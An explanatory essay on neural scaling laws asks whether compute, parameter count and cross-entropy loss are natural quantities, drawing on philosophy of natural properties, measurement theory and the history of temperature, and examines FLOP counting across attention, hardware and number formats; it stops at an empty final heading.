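# Whether compute, parameter count and cross-entropy loss are natural quantities for scientific laws

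## The quantities in a neural scaling law and how they are obtained

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's prediction error to the number of adjustable weights it has, the amount of data it learned from, and the amount of arithmetic used to train it. Most of these formulas are power laws. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor, whatever the starting value, so the graph is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The laws for language models are the best known because companies plan with them. A full-size training run costs too much to repeat, so a laboratory trains many small models, fits a curve to their errors, and extends the curve to predict the large model's error.

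In the formulas, N is the number of parameters, D the amount of data, C the training compute and L the loss, or error.

### Loss, parameters, data and compute

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the tokens in their text averaged 4.3 characters. At every position in the training text, a language model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

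Cross-entropy loss measures how well this went. Take the probability that the model gave to the correct token, take minus its logarithm, and average over the text. Suppose a model has read "The" and the text goes on "cat sat on the":

| Correct next token | Probability given to it | Minus the natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| sat | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| on | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| the | 0.90 | 0.105 |

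The last column adds up to 5.221, so the loss over these four tokens is 5.221 / 4 = 1.305 nats. The unit is nats because the logarithm is natural; in base 2 the loss would be 1.88 bits. A model that always spread its probability evenly over about 3.7 tokens, one of them correct, would have the same loss. A model that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, so its loss is the logarithm of the vocabulary size. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) gives this initial loss as 10.37 nats for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 10.82 for one of 50,257.

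N is the number of weights, the values that training adjusts. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the tables that turn tokens into vectors, while Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, include them. D is the number of training tokens. The size of the dataset and the number of tokens processed are equal as long as the model reads each token only once. Hoffmann and colleagues met this condition in the runs they fitted, but Kaplan and colleagues' standard run made nearly six passes through a dataset of about 23 billion tokens, processing about 131 billion in total. Their D is the size of the dataset.

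C follows from N and D, at least approximately. Nearly all the arithmetic in these networks is matrix multiplication, where each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. Processing a token therefore costs about 2N floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how the loss would change if each weight changed. It costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because at each layer the program computes one set of derivatives for the weights and another for the layer's inputs. That makes 2N + 4N = 6N per token, and over D tokens:

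C ≈ 6ND

The 6ND estimate leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues judged this omission small for the models they studied. Hoffmann and colleagues later counted each type of operation for models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals ranged from 1 percent below 6ND to 10 percent above it.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

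Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers, the network design behind nearly all language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found a separate power law for each input:

- L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters
- L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095, with D_c ≈ 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens
- L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050, with C_c ≈ 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days, a petaflop/s-day being 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs

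Each formula holds only when the other inputs are not the bottleneck. The law for parameters applies when there is plenty of data and training continues until the loss stops falling. The law for compute applies when the trainer has picked the best model size for the budget. The exponents are small, so returns diminish quickly. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. According to the formulas, enough parameters would also take the loss to zero, which cannot happen because nobody can predict text perfectly from what came before. Kaplan and colleagues therefore expected the trend to level off, but saw no sign of this in the range they tested.

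Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, fitted one formula to more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Here E is the irreducible loss, which should correspond to the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size. The third is the penalty for training it on a limited number of tokens.

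The two papers gave different advice. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, the 2020 results imply that a tenfold increase in compute should go into a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times more tokens. They found instead that both should grow about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the training steps smaller towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all models, so the loss measured midway through a run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop there. This made short training look worse and, indirectly, large models look better. To test the new advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters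 and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every test, including a broad set of exam questions, where it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0.

Neither set of constants is still in use, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) disputes the fit of the second. The joint form has lasted better, and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) still calls compute-optimal laws the dominant tool for turning a budget into a model size and a token count. Laboratories now fit their own constants. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's researchers trained models on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs and extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵, where the fitted optimum was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. This is 41 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio of 20. Many developers also depart from the optimum on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)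 notes, the ratio of 20 minimizes only the training loss for a fixed training budget, and a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards.

The form of the joint law has also needed additions. Good text is running short, so developers train on the same text more than once, but the joint law treats every token as new. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty that grows with the number of repetitions and with the size of the model relative to the unique data. They then trained a model at the settings calculated from each law. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the 2022 form gave 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data, while their law gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model reached the lower loss. The parameter count N has also become ambiguous, because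 some models use only part of their parameters for each token. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for any one token.

### One prediction worked through

The constants of 2022 are still good for seeing how the terms compare. For Chinchilla, N^0.34 is (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, or about 4,868, and 406.4 / 4,868 = 0.083. D^0.28 is (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, or about 2,517, and 410.7 / 2,517 = 0.163. Gopher goes the same way:

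| | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Model-size term, A/N^α | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Data term, B/D^β | 0.163 | 0.251 |
| Predicted loss (from unrounded terms) | 1.937 | 1.993 |
| Compute, 6ND | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOPs |

The constant E makes up about 87 percent of Chinchilla's predicted loss, the model-size term 4 percent and the data term 8 percent. Scaling can reduce only the last two terms, which together form the reducible loss and add up to a quarter of a nat. Including E in a comparison makes the relative difference between models much smaller. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 3 percent lower than Gopher's, while its reducible loss is 19 percent lower.

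### From two inputs to one

The joint law gives loss as a function of both N and D. Forecasters often want loss as a function of compute alone, which they can get by assuming that N and D are chosen to minimize loss for each compute budget. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) gives a compact derivation.

Fix C. Since C ≈ 6ND, choosing N also settles D, which must be C/(6N). A larger model shrinks the second term of the law and, by leaving fewer tokens, swells the third. The loss is lowest where a small change in N makes the two effects cancel, which happens when

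αA/N^α = βB/D^β

So at the optimum the two penalties stand in a fixed ratio, β to α, whatever the budget. If their ratio is fixed, both must shrink at the same rate as C grows, and solving for N and D gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Putting these back into the joint law leaves

L = E + K/C^κ, with κ = αβ/(α+β)

where K is a constant built from the others. With the 2022 values κ is 0.154. Doubling the compute cuts the reducible loss by 10 percent, and halving it takes about 91 times as much compute.

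This κ describes how the part of the loss above E falls with compute, so it does not correct the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues reported for the whole loss. Near 10²⁰ FLOPs, the whole loss on the 2022 curve falls with a local exponent of 0.054, close to theirs. At Chinchilla's budget, the local exponent is down to 0.019 because E makes up so much of the loss by then.

Loss also changes little near the optimum. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the printed constants give an optimum of roughly 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.930. That model is less than half the size of Chinchilla, but its predicted loss is only 0.007 nats lower. Hoffmann and colleagues reported 40 billion parameters from this method for Gopher's budget, and rounding in the printed exponents probably explains most of the difference. Their other two methods favored models closer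 to Chinchilla's size.

### Good fits and well-chosen variables

Kaplan and colleagues suggested reading their scaling relations as analogues of the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking its molecules. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare scaling laws to the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm, which scientists first found as regularities and later explained. Simon and colleagues write that nobody yet knows why loss falls as a power law or what sets the exponent.

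Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the values of N_c, D_c and C_c depend on the vocabulary size and the tokenization, and so "do not have a fundamental meaning". N_c, for example, is the model size at which the first law gives a loss of one nat per token, and the tokenizer determines what counts as a token. Kaplan and colleagues expected a change of tokenizer to multiply the loss by an overall factor. If that factor were 1.1, the exponent would stay at 0.076, but N_c would grow by a factor of 1.1^(1/0.076), or about 3.5. C_c would grow by a factor of about 6.7, because the exponent for compute is smaller.

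The warning applies only to the scale constants, not to the exponents. It also does not settle whether N, D, C and L were the right quantities to put into a law, which is a separate question from how well the curve fits. One can check the fit by holding back some runs and predicting their losses. When Bryant and Liu held back the tenth of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs that used the most compute, the 2022 form's predictions of their losses were off by about 2 percent. This is impressive, though less so than it sounds, because for a model like Chinchilla, 2 percent of the loss is roughly a sixth of the reducible part.

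A close fit does not show that a law's variables are natural quantities. If a laboratory trains all its models on one kind of chip at constant efficiency, the electricity each run consumes is proportional to its FLOPs. Plotting loss against kilowatt-hours then gives a power law with the same exponent and the same small errors as plotting it against compute. Few people would consider kilowatt-hours a basic quantity in a science of learning, because the next generation of chips would shift the curve without any change to the models. Lu makes a similar distinction and interprets C as "logical compute", the work that a model's design implies, regardless of the hardware that carries it out.

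Parameters, FLOPs and nats per token may be better suited to scientific laws than kilowatt-hours, or they may only have been tested less. Bryant and Liu state that any one fit holds for a single family of architectures, a single data distribution and a single training recipe, and that its constants absorb the effects of all three. This doesn't matter to a planner who keeps all three fixed. But anyone who treats parameter count (N) or compute (C) as a real magnitude, meaning that two systems behave alike because they share its value, has to explain what happens when the architecture, data or recipe changes.

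## What makes a quantity natural: four tests from philosophy and measurement theory

Philosophers call a property or quantity natural when it marks a real similarity between things. "Natural" here means the opposite of "arbitrary", not of "artificial", so a quantity that exists only in machines could still be natural. Measurement theory studies the related question of what must be true of objects before numbers can represent them.

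### Natural properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, counts every class of things as a property, however miscellaneous its members. Being a donkey is a property, and so is belonging to a class that contains one donkey, the Moon and a teapot. Any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so sharing a property does not in itself make them similar. Lewis therefore singles out a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property resemble one another, and natural properties are relevant to what things can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. For example, being metallic may be an imperfectly natural property, based on a family of closely related, more basic ones.

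An example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows why this matters for prediction. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald observed before the date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses make different predictions about every emerald found later. Philosophers who work with naturalness generally say we should predict green emeralds because green is the more natural property, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, they disagree about how naturalness and prediction are connected. Anyone who extends a scaling law from small models to large ones assumes that its variables are more like green than like grue.

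Lewis also needs natural properties to define a law of nature. He takes the laws to be the regularities in the description of the world that best balances simplicity and information. But if any vocabulary is allowed, any theory can be made simple. However complicated the theory is, we can invent a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in other worlds. The theory can then be stated as "everything is F".

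The same trick works on the loss L. If we define the "quality" Q of a language model as 1/(L − 1.69), the law L = 1.69 + 1/Q perfectly fits every model with a loss above 1.69. But it predicts nothing, because we can't calculate Q without first measuring L.

Lewis's remedy is to let the fundamental laws mention only perfectly natural properties. Scientists therefore discover laws and natural properties together, with no list of natural quantities to consult in advance. Physicists posited the quark colours, for example, because they could find no satisfactory laws without them. Some critics object that scientists could then have a true theory and still be wrong about the laws, because the theory's basic terms might not be natural. The encyclopedia's answer is that the possibility of error does not usually rule out knowledge. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* instead rebuilds Lewis's accounts,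 including his account of laws, without perfectly natural properties.

Lewis treats naturalness as objective, so green would be more natural than grue even if nobody had ever existed. Other philosophers think naturalness depends partly on human purposes. Richard Boyd, as Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) describe his view, holds that natural kinds come from an interplay between people's interests in classifying and the causal features of the world. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, proposes that natural kinds are the categories that would serve agents with many different aims and abilities, not only humans. By that standard, a quantity that helps a budget planner, a learning theorist and someone assessing a model's dangers has a better claim to be natural than one that helps only the planner.

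### Scales and units

One can order rods by length by laying them side by side, and join them end to end. Joining works like addition in that neither the order nor the grouping of the rods changes the total length. These properties allow numbers to represent lengths. The representational theory of measurement, which David Krantz and colleagues set out in detail in 1971, generalizes this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the theory defines measurement as a mapping from relations among objects to relations among numbers. Only the numerical relations that correspond to relations among the objects carry information.

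Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry. He put counts among the ratio scales and later gave them a category of their own.

| Scale | Example | Permitted change | A statement that survives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any one-to-one swap | These two are different players |
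| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | This mineral is harder |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Multiply by a positive constant, add a constant | This rise was twice as large |
| Ratio | Length, mass, kelvins | Multiply by a positive constant | This rod is twice as long |
| Absolute | Counts | None | There are seven eggs |

An object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. In kelvins the two temperatures are about 333 and 303, a ratio of 1.1.

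Parameters, tokens and floating-point operations are counts, so they are on an absolute scale, the strictest kind. Loss is on a ratio scale, because converting nats to bits multiplies every value by 1.44 and a loss of zero means perfect prediction. The zero of reducible loss, though, is the irreducible loss, which has to be estimated. For the same predicted total losses, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 19 percent below Gopher's if the irreducible loss is 1.69, but 14 percent below if it is 1.59.

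A quantity can have a good scale without being natural. For example, the number of letters in a model's name is a count, just as the number of parameters is. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to how designers of statistical software rely on Stevens's types, but the types are still useful for checking which statements depend on a choice of unit.

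Some attributes can be measured without joining objects together. In 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that one can sometimes construct scales for two attributes from their joint effect, such as scales for the temperature and pressure of a gas from its volume. This works only if the effects combine in the right way, as they do in the joint scaling law of 2022, which adds a term for model size to a term for data. The law therefore implies that if the larger of two models has the lower loss after some number of tokens, it has the lower loss after every other number too. Researchers can check this prediction without fitting a curve. It may fail when developers repeat the same text many times, since the penalty that Lovelace and colleagues added for repetition depends on model size and data together.

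Units raise another question about the law. With plentiful data it reduces to

L − E = A/N^α

The left side is in nats per token, so the right side must be too. A must therefore have the unit nats per token times parameters to the power α, where α is 0.34 with the 2022 constants. If N is measured in billions of parameters instead, A falls from 406.4 to 0.354, and the model-size term for Chinchilla is still 0.083.

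So the size of A means little by itself. Suppose a second laboratory fits α = 0.36 and A = 500. Its A is larger than 406.4 when N counts single parameters, but when N is in billions, the second laboratory's A becomes 0.288 and the first becomes 0.354. The exponent is the same in either unit. With α = 0.34, halving the model-size term takes about 7.7 times as many parameters, however they are counted.

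Rewriting the law removes the fractional unit, but the constant is still arbitrary. The new constant, A^(1/α), is the model size at which the model-size term equals one unit of loss. It is about 47 million parameters when loss is measured in nats and 139 million when it is measured in bits. Like N_c in the 2020 law, it has no fundamental meaning.

None of this disqualifies the law. Kepler found that the square of a planet's orbital period divided by the cube of its average distance from the Sun is nearly the same for every planet. That constant also has an odd unit, seconds squared per cubic metre. Newton's theory later explained the constant in terms of the Sun's mass and the strength of gravity, neither of which appears in Kepler's law. The coefficient A may likewise depend on things the scaling law leaves out, such as the architecture and the training recipe. N is a count, so treating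 it as a pure number also avoids the odd unit.

### How temperature became a quantity

Early instruments called thermoscopes showed only which of two things was hotter. According to Sherry (2011), the chemist Joseph Black's work around 1760 made it possible to distinguish thermoscopes from thermometers, which show how much hotter one thing is than another. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how scientists then tried to find out which thermometers were right.

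*Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on the book of the same name, describes a circularity in measuring temperature. We cannot observe temperature directly, so we observe something else, such as the volume of mercury, and infer the temperature from a law connecting the two. But to test that law, we would already need to know the temperature. The choice of fluid also mattered, because thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between. When mercury read 50 degrees, alcohol read 44 and water 26.

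The physicist Ernst Mach argued that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly, because "equal steps of temperature" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a standard fluid. This view is called conventionalism. A conventionalist can still prefer the thermometer that gives the simplest laws of heat.

A realist holds that temperature has a value whether or not anyone measures it, so at most one of the three fluids measured it correctly. Realists argue that their opponents cannot easily explain what scientists mean by measurement error, or why scientists work so hard to reduce it. Realism also offers a simple reason why different methods often give similar results, which is that they respond to the same fact.

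In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to settle which liquid made the most accurate thermometer by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating what the temperature of the mixture should be. At a calculated 40 degrees on his scale, where water boiled at 80, mercury came closest with a reading of 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. But De Luc had assumed that each degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, which John Dalton rejected, so his test of how liquids expand depended on a law of heat that was just as uncertain.

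Henri Victor Regnault, whose results appeared in 1847, required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another. He relied on the principle that a real property cannot have two values in the same situation. Mercury thermometers failed this test because the type of glass affected the reading. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, two mercury thermometers read 360.5 and 354. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* calls this kind of agreement a minimal condition for measurement and notes that it did not prove the air thermometer correct. When Regnault used a different gas, the readings differed from those of air by up to 3 degrees.

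William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature without relying on the properties of air or any other substance, as a later lecture of NYU's *Inventing Temperature* describes. His definition of 1854 uses an ideal engine that takes in heat at one temperature, turns part of it into work and gives off the rest at a lower temperature. The ratio of the higher temperature to the lower is defined as the ratio of the heat taken in to the heat given off. If the engine takes in 400 units of heat and gives off 300, the temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3, whatever fluid the engine contains.

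Nobody can build such an engine, so Thomson and James Joule measured how real gases change temperature when they flow through a narrow opening, and used the results to calculate corrections to the air thermometer. The correction was only about 0.4 degrees at 300 degrees. Physicists later refined the method by calculating a first correction from uncorrected temperatures and recalibrating the thermometer. They could then repeat the calculation with the better values. This procedure is circular, but that does no harm if the corrections keep shrinking, which physicists have to check for each gas.

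Chang concludes that true values of temperature came into being only when scientists succeeded in measuring it. Realists can interpret the same history differently. Still, conventionalists have to accept that although scientists could choose a standard thermometer, they could not choose whether other thermometers would agree with it.

### A constructed index

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services a country produces in a year. Statisticians need prices to add computers to bread, and to compare two years they must choose which year's prices to use.

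Suppose a country produces 10 computers at $1,000 each and 5,000 loaves at $2 each. The next year it produces 20 computers at $500 each, and the number and price of loaves stay the same. At the first year's prices, output grew from $20,000 to $30,000, or 50 percent. At the second year's prices, it grew from $15,000 to $20,000, or 33 percent. Both figures are correct, and the United States uses a geometric average of the two, which here gives 41 percent. The growth rate therefore depends on a convention, unlike the ratio of two temperature rises, which is the same in Celsius and kelvins.

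Convention also determines what GDP counts. If two parents pay each other to look after each other's children instead of their own, GDP rises although the amount of childcare stays the same.

GDP is still useful, for example to a finance ministry forecasting tax revenue. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016) argue that anyone who proposes a measure should show that its values indicate, accurately enough, what it is meant to measure. This is a reasonable demand to make of an index, which can meet it for one purpose but not for another.

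### The four tests

These cases suggest four tests for the quantities in a scaling law.

1. Invariance under redescription: does the value stay the same when only the description or implementation of a system changes, apart from a permitted change of unit?
2. Sufficiency: do systems with equal values behave alike?
3. Independent measurement: can someone find the value without assuming the law?
4. Theoretical role: does the quantity appear in derivations that explain the law?

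A quantity can pass some of these tests and fail others. The electricity used in a training run can be measured independently with a meter, but it fails invariance because it depends on the chip. The number of letters in a model's name is easy to count but fails sufficiency. The invented "quality" Q passes sufficiency for loss because models with equal Q have equal loss by definition, but this is worthless because Q can't be measured independently.

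Sufficiency also depends on which behaviour is in question. Two bodies at the same temperature exchange no net heat when they touch, whatever they are made of. They can differ in almost every other way, but this is not considered a defect of temperature. A law about loss only requires that models with the same number of parameters and training tokens reach about the same loss. Predicting what those models can do requires a stronger kind of sufficiency.

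The test of theoretical role takes the longest to apply, because a quantity that has no theory yet may gain one later. Regnault's air thermometers gave consistent readings before Thomson connected temperature to the ideal engine, and Kepler's law was useful long before Newton explained it. Theorists have already proposed derivations of scaling laws, though some use different quantities from the ones engineers count.

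Passing any of the tests is a matter of degree. Regnault's mercury thermometers agreed closely between 0 and 100 degrees but disagreed at higher temperatures, so mercury worked well enough for measuring the weather but poorly for furnaces. Parameter count may similarly work well within one family of models but badly across several. Anyone who claims that a quantity passes a test therefore has to specify over what range of systems, how closely, and for what purpose.

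## Counting floating-point operations across architectures, number formats and hardware

A computer performs a definite number of operations when it trains a model, but the training compute (C) in a scaling law depends on which of them researchers count. People who estimate C from a model's design usually leave out some of the operations the design requires, and the chips also perform operations it doesn't require.

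### Matrix products

Multiplying an *a* × *b* matrix by a *b* × *c* matrix produces *ac* entries. Each entry is a sum of *b* products, which takes *b* multiplications and about *b* additions, so the total is about 2*abc* FLOPs. If the first matrix represents *a* tokens and the second holds a layer's *bc* weights, this is the 2 FLOPs per weight per token used to derive 6*ND*. Hog, Mallik and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models*, apply the same rule to networks that make predictions from tables, and count the backward pass as twice the forward pass. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, argue that this ratio is often close to 2 to 1.

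Even 2abc depends on conventions. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction. Chip makers count this as two operations, while some profiling programs count it as one and so report half the total. The formula also applies only to the standard way of multiplying matrices. Lemieux and Overton (2026) point out in *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* that the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n³ with the standard method, but as about n^2.81 with Strassen's algorithm. Few people use Strassen's algorithm in practice, but anyone who did could train the same model with fewer FLOPs, so a FLOP count depends on the algorithm as well as the model.

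Most FLOP counts include only matrix products. Leaving out the other operations is harmless because matrix products make up 99.8 percent of the FLOPs in a typical transformer layer, according to a measurement cited in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026).

### Attention and the length of the context

The estimate 6ND covers products of data with weights, but a transformer also multiplies data by data. In the step called attention, the network compares each token with the others in its context, the stretch of text it reads at once, and then combines information from the tokens that match. Suppose the context has T tokens and the network represents each one as a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Comparing every token with every other is a product of a T × d matrix and a d × T matrix, which costs 2T²d FLOPs. Combining the information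 costs another 2T²d. Dividing by T gives 4Td per token in each layer, and the backward pass brings this to 12Td. Training therefore takes

6N + 12 × layers × d × T

In their 2022 report on the language model PaLM, Google's researchers used a formula for FLOPs per token whose attention term has a coefficient of 12. Kaplan and colleagues gave a coefficient of 6, which makes their attention term half as large.

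The smaller term accounts for causal masking. A model that learns to predict the next token must not use later tokens, so it ignores all comparisons with them. On average, only half the context comes before a token, so only half of the products affect the result. Some attention programs skip most of the masked half, while others calculate it and discard it.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the FLOPs per training token are:

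| | Context of 4,096 tokens | Context of 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 6N | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Attention, masked half left out | 3.2 × 10⁹ (8% of 6N) | 1.0 × 10¹¹ (2.5 times 6N) |
| Attention, masked half included | 6.4 × 10⁹ (15% of 6N) | 2.1 × 10¹¹ (4.9 times 6N) |

At the longer context, 6N is only 29 percent of the total by the first attention formula and 17 percent by the second, and the two totals differ by a factor of 1.7. In a standard transformer N is about 12 × layers × d², so the smaller attention term equals 6N when T reaches 12d, or about 49,000 tokens for this model. Kaplan and colleagues trained with contexts of 1,024 tokens, so they could safely ignore the attention term. Developers today often do most of the training with a short context and lengthen it near the end, so the error for a whole run is smaller than the error at the longer context in the right-hand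 column.

Leaving attention out of compute estimates can move the points on a scaling plot. Hog and colleagues trained more than 6,000 small networks, with 1,826 to 553,482 parameters, and found that a counting tool had omitted the attention products from some of their estimates. Attention accounts for a large share of the compute in such narrow networks. For a width of 32 and a table of 800 rows and 17 columns, with half of the rows labelled, their formula assigns 1.7 times as much arithmetic to attention as to the weights inside the layers. They recalculated the compute of the affected runs, which meant that the recorded losses no longer matched the budgets at which they had planned to compare models. They therefore interpolated between neighbouring measurements to estimate the losses at a common set of budgets.

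### Implied and executed operations

Everything so far concerns the operations that a model's design implies. The chips that train it also perform others.

Some of the extra operations come from padding. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers train on, multiply matrices in tiles of fixed size. If a matrix has 4,100 rows and the tiles have 128, the program fills the rest of the last tile with zeros and the chip processes 4,224 rows, 3 percent more than the matrix has. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at the chip maker NVIDIA, found an average overhead of 2 to 3 percent for large matrices whose dimensions were multiples of 128. For matrices with fewer than 512 rows, the overhead could exceed 50 percent.

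Recomputation also adds operations. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers can discard them and calculate them again when needed. A training step normally takes as many operations as three forward passes. Full recomputation raises this to four, an increase of a third, without changing the weight updates.

Engineers measure efficiency by utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that a job achieves. They usually divide the FLOPs implied by the model's design by the elapsed time and compare the result with the peak. Pedersen and colleagues instead estimated utilization from two hardware readings on each chip, the share of clock cycles in which its matrix-multiplication units were busy and its clock speed. Their method requires no information about the model. They first tested it on random matrix multiplications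 of known size, 500 for each combination of chip and number format. After they corrected for padding, at least 95 percent of the estimates in every combination were within 2 percentage points of the true utilization.

Pedersen and colleagues then compared the two methods on 608 training jobs that ran on NVIDIA's H100 chips over two weeks in 2025, using between 8 and 5,888 chips each. The averages were nearly identical, at 25.1 percent for the formulas and 25.0 percent for the hardware readings. The methods agreed much less well on individual jobs, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they removed 82 jobs for which the training software had used a wrong formula.

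One of those jobs ran on 288 chips and reported 54.27 percent utilization, which made it look like one of the best in the fleet, but the hardware readings gave 25.58 percent. The model compressed each token's vector from 2,048 numbers to 512 before a large part of the calculation, but the formula still used 2,048, which inflated the FLOP count about threefold. With the correct width, the formula gave 18.45 percent, which is lower than the hardware figure, as one would expect if the chips were also doing work such as padding. In another group of jobs, the software counted every layer as a standard transformer layer, although many were not, and reported 24.51 percent where the hardware readings gave 15.56.

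The two methods can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. For a model that generates images and video, the formula put chip utilization at 26 percent and the hardware measurement put it at 34 percent, because the formula left out recomputation. Including recomputation raised the formula's result to 33 percent. The 34 percent figure is better for judging how busy the chips are, but 26 percent is better for a scaling law because recomputation doesn't change the trained model.

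The study gives some evidence that compute passes the test of independent measurement, because the hardware readings don't depend on any scaling law and they revealed a threefold error in C that nobody had noticed. But the readings measure busy cycles, and converting these to FLOPs requires knowing how many operations the chip performs per cycle, which depends on the number format.

### Number formats

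A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a significand, like a number in scientific notation. In binary, 6.5 is 1.101 × 2², with the significand 1.101 and the exponent 2. More bits for the exponent give a wider range, and more bits for the significand give finer distinctions. The leading 1 needs no storage. Networks once trained in 32-bit numbers, but developers now use much shorter formats for most of the arithmetic:

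| Format | Bits | Exponent bits | Stored significand bits | Measured speed on a GB200 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| binary32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | – |
| tensorfloat32 | 19 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1.78 |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3.27 |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6.10 |

The speeds are relative to tensorfloat32 and come from Pedersen and colleagues' tests with large matrices. The theoretical speed ratios are 2, 4 and 8. NVFP4, which NVIDIA announced in 2025, has only 16 possible bit patterns to represent values between −6 and 6, so it rounds 6.5 to 6. To cover a wider range, programs give each block of 16 numbers a shared scale factor.

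Short formats need fewer logic gates and less energy, mainly because of multiplication. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Circuits on a chip work in a similar way, so the number of logic gates grows with the square of the length of the significand. Including the leading 1, the significand has 24 bits in binary32 and 8 in bfloat16, which gives 576 pairs of bits to multiply in binary32 and 64 in bfloat16. Energy use also falls. In the figures that Lemieux and Overton reproduce for one generation of chips, a multiplication takes 1,310 femtojoules in binary32 and 210 in bfloat16.

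So two training runs can have the same C even if one required several times as much circuitry, energy or time as the other. People who report speeds know this and state the number format. For example, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the performance of xAI's Colossus as 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Reports of the total operations in a training run usually omit the format.

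Leaving the number format out of an operation count makes sense if an operation in a short format contributes as much to learning as one in a long format. This is roughly true between 32 and 16 bits. According to Lemieux and Overton, bfloat16 succeeded because developers could substitute it for binary32 without changing their training algorithms. They also give an example where narrow formats reduce accuracy by a small but measurable amount. Some researchers describe such a loss as a reduction in the model's effective parameter count.

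### The European Commission's counting rules

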